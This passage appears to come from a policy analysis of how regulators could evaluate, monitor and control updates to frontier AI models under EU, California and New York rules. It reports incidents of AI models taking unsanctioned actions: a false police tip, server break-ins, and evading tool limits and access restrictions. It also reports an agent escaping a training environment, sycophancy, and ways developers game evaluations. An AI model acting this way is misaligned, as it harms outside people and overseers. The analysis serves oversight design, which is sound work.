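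The deadline for reporting an incident is much shorter, at 72 hours after the developer determines that one has happened or has facts that make it reasonable to believe so. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement with the Department of Financial Services before operating a frontier model in New York. A missing or false statement can bring a fine of $1,000 a day, according to PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828*. The statement covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, so a model update doesn't require a new one.

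The department can make rules under the law, so New York could later define "substantially modified" without new legislation. The department would have to avoid a definition so precise that developers design updates to fall just short of it.

The federal government may limit both state laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports that President Trump signed an executive order on December 11, 2025 telling federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard". *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* also describes the New York law as in tension with the administration's push for a single federal law. The order does not cancel any state law, since that would take a court ruling or an act of Congress. New York signed its law after the order and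 later amended it. California's SB 53, by its own terms, gives way to federal law where the two conflict.

### One update under all three laws

Suppose a company with $20 billion in revenue has signed the Code. It trained a model using 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations and sells it in the EU, California and New York. The company then retrains the model on long autonomous tasks, and the new version reliably completes eight-hour tasks instead of two-hour ones. It plans to release the new version under the same name on Monday, February 1, 2027.

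In the EU, the company can hardly deny that the change is material, because the Code names further training as an example and the ability has quadrupled. It has to repeat the full risk assessment and finish the updated Model Report before release. If the model's biology scores haven't risen, the company may be able to treat it as similarly safe for biological risk and skip outside evaluators for that risk. It would still need them for hacking and loss of control, since longer autonomous work plausibly makes both risks worse. If their testing takes 20 business days, the evaluators would have to start by January 4.

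The AI Office might not see the report until after the model is public. The company must give it access within five business days of confirming the update internally, so if it confirms and releases the update on February 1, the deadline is February 8. If the Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, it can allow up to 15 more business days, until March 1. In that case, the company must send a shorter interim report without delay, explaining why it considers the risks acceptable.

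In California and New York, the company's duty depends on how its own framework defines a substantial modification. If the definition includes a doubling of task length, the company must publish a transparency report by February 1. If it includes only a fourfold rise in training compute, the retraining probably doesn't qualify, and the company can release the update without publishing anything.

| | EU | California | New York |
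|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides whether the update counts | Company, using the Code's examples | Company, using its own definition | Company, using its own definition |
| Due by February 1 | Full assessment and updated Model Report | Transparency report, if the update counts | Transparency report, if the update counts |
| Who receives it | AI Office, by February 8 or as late as March 1 | Anyone, on the company's website | Anyone, on the company's website |
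| Approval needed | None | None | None |

The laws also differ on what the company must report if the updated model causes harm. Suppose that in March the model, while working for a customer, breaks into another company's servers and causes $10 million in damage, but injures nobody. Under the Code, the company probably has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. In California and New York, it probably would not have to report the incident. Those states' laws define a critical safety incident as one that involves a death or injury, harm on a catastrophic scale (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage), or a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

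### Vague words and self-judgement

All three laws depend on terms such as "material" and "substantial", which the developer interprets first, as manufacturers do under FDA's older rule and operators do under the nuclear rule. An NRC inspector can compare an operator's reasoning with eight fixed criteria, but California's attorney general can compare a developer's conduct only with what the developer has written about itself.

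There is a reasonable case for leaving the definitions open. Fixed compute multiples missed important changes when developers used them, and a legislature would probably have chosen a worse number than the developers did. Publishing each company's definition also lets researchers compare them and embarrass the companies with the laxest ones. Industry wanted even more freedom. *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2502120009*, a submission on a draft of the Code in the Bundestag lobby register, asked for report updates only after "major shifts in a model's risk profile". The final Code kept the six-month updates, with exceptions.

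The EU's approach is the strongest of the three on this point because the Code lists examples that a developer would struggle to explain away and the Commission can test the model itself. Its penalties are also large enough to matter. For the company in the example, 3% of turnover is $600 million, while California's maximum for one violation is $1 million, or 0.005% of its revenue.

Letting developers judge their own updates works worst when they don't expect an update to matter, as with the OpenAI update that made GPT-4o more flattering. OpenAI would probably have seen no reason to revise a Model Report under the Code, and the two state laws concern catastrophic risks, which don't include flattery.

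## How a frontier AI oversight body could combine the three tools

The EU's AI Office, Britain's AISI and the American testing centre each use some of the three tools. None yet combines testing every important version of a frontier model, monitoring the model in use and controlling how its developer changes it. A body that did all three would have to divide a small staff among tools that catch different problems.

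| | Snapshot evaluation | Continuous monitoring | Change control |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it finds | Dangerous abilities that testers thought to look for | Harm and unexpected behaviour in real use | Changes that need a test |
| How fast | Before release, if testers get the model early | Days to months after the event | Before the change or soon after |
| Staff cost | High for each version | Low for automatic scans, high for reading what they flag | Low for each change, plus audits |
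| Access needed | The model without safeguards, its tools and a large token budget | Logs and incident records, marked by version | Version history, the developer's reasons and its own test results |
| How a developer can game it | Submit a weaker version or train on the tests | Search the logs rarely or narrowly | Call a large change small, or split it up |

Snapshot tests can also reveal how a model behaves, but realistic tests carry risks. In a 2026 test, AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network and left the internet connection on, as was then its normal practice. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. This implies a true rate between about 11% and 35% for a model without its usual cyber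 safeguards. AISI no longer leaves the connection on by default, which protects outsiders but makes it harder to learn what a model would do on the real internet.

Outside reviewers also depend on the terms the developer sets. METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, reviewed part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose that they worked only from the report and that Anthropic could veto publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR expects different terms in future. A public body would need standing access, so that its staff could examine any version and its records at any time. The developer should be able to block publication only of details that would help an attacker.

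### A 90-day illustration

The numbers in this example are invented. A lab makes a major release every 90 days and updates it six times, at 14-day intervals, before the next one. A full evaluation takes 30 team-days, or six weeks for one team. A quick check takes three team-days.

| Approach | Team-days per 90 days | Days the public uses a fully evaluated version | Days the public uses a quickly checked version |
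|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluate only the release | 30 | 14 | 0 |
| Evaluate all seven versions | 210 | 90 | 0 |
| Sort the changes: evaluate the release and one update, check the other five | 75 | 28 | 62 |

A team has about 64 working days in a 90-day cycle, so evaluating everything for one lab would take more than three teams, while sorting would take just over one. For five labs, evaluating everything would take about 16 teams and sorting about six.

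The table assumes that the lab hands over each version early enough for the body to finish testing it before release. A single team that began on release day would finish on day 42, four weeks after the first update had replaced the version it was testing. Few labs would delay an update for six weeks, but three teams could evaluate one in two weeks if they could split the work evenly.

### One wrongly sorted update

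Suppose the lab correctly reports its second update, on day 28, as the major one. Its third, on day 42, lets the model summarise its earlier work and so work for longer. The lab describes this as a memory improvement. The body's quick check uses only short tasks, and the scores barely move. A full evaluation would have shown that the model can now complete hacking tasks that take a person 12 hours.

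The mistake lasts longer than that version's 14 days because the next three updates keep the same ability, and quick checks that compare each update only with the version before it would find nothing new. The body saves 27 team-days, but the public has the untested ability for 48 days, until the next major release.

The body could reduce this risk by fully evaluating one of the five "minor" updates in each cycle, chosen at random. In the example, an audit of the third, fourth, fifth or sixth update would find the new ability, so the chance of catching it is 80%. The average exposure falls from 48 days to about 26, leaving out the time the audit takes. The workload rises from 75 team-days to 102, still less than half of what evaluating everything would take. Two teams could do this and have about 26 days left for incidents. The lab also has less reason to sort updates dishonestly if it can't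 predict which one the body will pick.

Staged release, in which a small share of users gets an update first, offers some further protection. If 1% of a service's 500 million weekly users had the update for a week without harm, the rule of three would put the rate of harm below about one user in 1.7 million. However, the calculation works only if the lab recognises harm, which OpenAI failed to do in its small trial of the flattering GPT-4o update. An attacker can also wait for the full release.

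Another drawback of delaying a release is what Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, call an overhang, where a lab builds up abilities that it could release all at once. The lab can also use the stronger model in the meantime. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Anthropic has published figures for three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, and that the latest scored well above its best public model. Oversight that starts at release would miss such models, but models can cause harm before release. The OpenAI agent that hacked Hugging Face was still in testing.

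### Safety cases that expire

A safety case, a written argument that a system is safe enough under stated conditions, serves much the same purpose as a nuclear plant's written safety baseline. Anthropic's risk reports and the Model Reports required by the EU's Code are already close to being safety cases. At the pace in the example, a safety case written every six months would have to cover 14 versions.

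Reviewing the case on a fixed schedule is therefore too slow on its own. The case should also state what would invalidate it. For instance, it might hold only while the model cannot complete five-hour hacking tasks with 50 million tokens. An update that breaks this condition ends the case, whatever the lab calls the update.

Larsen and colleagues, writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, consider a promise to write a "viable safety case" easier to game than a numerical limit. The criticism is fair when the developer chooses both the argument and the standard for judging it. It is weaker if the oversight body sets the conditions and runs the tests, though the body then has to know which conditions matter.

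### Choosing the trigger

Training compute is the easiest trigger to write into a law, but it misses a lot. According to 机器之心, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, often far less. That is below the threshold in the California and New York laws, so they may not cover most of those models. The memory change in the example would add no training compute.

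Benchmark scores reflect what a model can do, however the developer achieved it. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index and has estimated that the best models improve by about 0.6 units a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. A body could require a full evaluation whenever a model had gained 0.15 units, or three months' progress at that rate, since its last evaluation. Several small updates could then together trigger an evaluation. But developers can train for known benchmarks, and a general index may hardly change when a model gets much better at one dangerous task.

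New tools, uses and token budgets are easier to check than either. The lab knows whether it has given a model web access or let it run for longer, and a tester can often confirm it in an afternoon. A rule that always treated such changes as major would have covered the memory update, but not the flattering version of GPT-4o, which got no new tools.

The body should probably use several triggers and act on whichever comes first. A false alarm uses 30 team-days in the example, but a missed change can leave a dangerous ability in public use for weeks.

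### OpenAI's perplexity yardstick

On November 22, 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed another measure, perplexity. It comes from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. If the model gives probability *p*ᵢ to the *i*-th correct token in a text of *N* tokens, its loss is −(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ, and its perplexity is *e* raised to that loss. A lower perplexity means the model predicts the text better. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of about 0.69 and a perplexity of 2.

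*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki as expecting "further transformative capabilities" when the log-perplexity of models reaches about 0.68 to 0.7. Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross them until people can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. One possible milestone is a successor to the monitors that read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. The proposal ties change control to monitoring, since the limit can move as monitoring improves.

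A week later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, backed shared limits. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not propose where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a lab that crossed it.

Comparing labs is harder than the formula suggests, because each lab cuts text into tokens in its own way. Suppose two equally good models each have a loss of 1.05 per word. If one uses 1.5 tokens per word and the other uses two, their losses per token are 0.70 and 0.525. A limit of 0.68 per token would stop the second model but not the first. Davidmanheim argues that Anthropic's models would look closer to a limit than they are for this reason. An outside body could solve much of the problem by measuring loss per character on a shared text that no lab has trained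 on.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4. He welcomed OpenAI's data, published Anthropic's own loss figures and called loss an excellent research tool. But Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, objects that it ignores reinforcement learning, which comes later in training. The figures he used appear in 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) and Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*:

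| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Overall capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About the same as o1 and o3 | 127 |
| o1 | About the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |
| o3 | About the same as GPT-4o | 149 |

A perplexity limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 scored higher. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026) notes that OpenAI's own chart shows little change in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years apart. Almost all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from training after pretraining.

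Kaplan's second objection is that the number is easy to game. A lab that wants to stay above the limit gains by making its loss look worse, which it can do almost for free by adjusting how it trains. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. The model assigns a probability of zero to the first Z in the test text, so its loss is infinite, yet it may be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that trick, but catching subtler ones would require experts who can read the training code and data.

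His third objection is that if labs are barred from improving pretraining, they will put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for this stage and evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would also track a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research.

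The objections to using perplexity as the only limit are strong. They matter less if it is one of several triggers, because a trigger only has to start an evaluation, and other triggers can catch what it misses. Perplexity still wouldn't help much with the updates in the 90-day example, because labs usually make such updates by further training an existing model, so the pretraining score stays the same through all six updates. It is useful mainly for spotting a new generation of model early, before reinforcement learning and possibly months before release.

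Larsen and colleagues would support the limit as it stands if a reasonable third party judged compliance. They would prefer that it also restrict research on better pretraining methods, because labs could otherwise save up improvements and use them all when the limit rose. They also think that further training of current pretrained models, without more pretraining, may be enough to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build better models despite the limit.

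### A false tip found 81 days later

On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, and it went to the spam folder, according to *AI-generated homicide tip to Philadelphia police went to spam folder* (Wilson, 2026). *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (IANS, 2026) reports that the model wrote that it might have information about a case and had seen someone matching the description. Anthropic told the police on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*. That was 81 days after the tip, almost as long as the release cycle in the example.

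The tip was one of several cases that Anthropic disclosed on October 9 in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had also exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used URL shorteners to evade limits on its web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic said the cases had minimal impact and were much less serious than the break-ins it had reported earlier in the year.

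The incidents were minor, but the delay in finding them suggests a problem with monitoring. They occurred in Anthropic's own evaluations and internal use, where it had the records and no customer privacy to protect. Nobody outside the company raised an alarm, since the forms that reached spam folders looked like ordinary spam. Legal deadlines for reporting incidents generally start when the developer learns of the incident, so a developer that rarely searches its logs can meet all of them. An oversight body could also set a deadline for searching the logs, such as 14 days, so that the results arrive before the next update.

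A quick search can miss incidents. After Claude models broke into outside computer systems during cyber evaluations, Anthropic had an AI agent search about 141,000 transcripts, and reported three incidents in July. The search missed some transcripts from tests with internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company noticed them in August while collecting material that METR, an outside evaluator, had requested. They contained a fourth incident, from January.

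Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts. A first filter flagged 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed those. A person who spent one minute on each flagged transcript would need about 77 years of full-time work, so human staff can't replace the automated review. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

Finding all four incidents is weaker evidence than it sounds. A scan that caught only 47% of incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time, and Anthropic designed this one knowing what the four looked like. An oversight body could test the scan better by planting, say, 100 fake incidents in the logs. If the scan found them all, it would probably miss fewer than 3% of incidents of that kind.

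*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic also cut live web access for its internal evaluations. That was a sensible precaution, but tests without the web are poor evidence of how Claude will behave for customers who give it web access. The evaluators need realistic copies of websites, or they will have to rely on monitoring after release to observe that behavior.

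### Privacy

Customers' conversations are more sensitive than test transcripts. An oversight body that received every conversation would hold the medical worries, business plans and confessions of hundreds of millions of people, and thieves and other government agencies would want them.

The developer could run the scans on its own computers and report how many conversations each version of the model handled, how many the scans flagged and for what. The body's staff would then need to read only a small sample of the flagged conversations, on the developer's premises and with names removed. They should also read some that the scans did not flag, because a low number of flags could mean that the scans are too narrow rather than that the model is safe.

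Reading a random sample of conversations can't rule out rare harms. If staff read 3,000 unflagged conversations and found nothing wrong, the rate of missed cases could still be as high as one in 1,000, or up to 100,000 missed cases among 100 million conversations. The body therefore has to rely mostly on planted incidents, complaints and reports from victims. Protecting privacy this way also makes the body dependent on the developer's software, so it should test that software as carefully as the model.

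### Open-weight models

Nobody can centrally monitor open-weight models, such as those from DeepSeek and Z.ai. People run copies on their own computers, so the developer can't read the logs, update the copies or switch them off.

On the other hand, the published file never changes, which removes one of the problems that defeated investigators elsewhere. But users can still remove its safeguards, train it further, or run it with better software and more tokens.

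An oversight body would therefore need to put most of its effort into one evaluation before publication. Testers should assume that the safeguards will be removed, and should try to train the model to cause the harm they fear, as a hostile user would. Afterwards they could repeat the test every six months with the best tools then available. Each repeat would take 30 team-days, a fifth of the 150 team-days needed to sort six months of changes to the hosted model in the example.

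If a later test gives a bad result, the oversight body can't undo the publication, but it can warn the people who defend computer networks or screen orders for dangerous biological materials. The bigger difficulty is that a government has little legal power to make a foreign developer wait, though it can put conditions on the companies that host the model in its own country.

### Emergency fixes

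Some changes should never wait for an evaluation. If OpenAI's correction to the flattering version of GPT-4o had required a two-week review, the worse model would have stayed in use during that time. FedRAMP already lets cloud providers make emergency changes first and send their notices afterward.

The safest emergency fix is to return to a version that the body has already evaluated, or to switch off one of the model's tools. Neither needs a new test, as long as the lab keeps the old versions ready to run. A lab should also be able to stop without permission. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an agent escaped from a training environment. Requiring a lab to justify such a pause in advance would be perverse.

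A new fix is riskier because it may cause a new fault, as Tesla's first camera check for remote parking did in snow. The lab could release the fix at once, notify the body within a day and keep a copy of the version it replaced. The body would then do a three-day check, and permission to use the fix would lapse after 14 days unless it had passed. Without that limit, a lab in a hurry could call any update an emergency. The body should count the emergencies each lab declares, since a lab with four in a 90-day cycle is either releasing updates too early or using the exception to avoid the checks.
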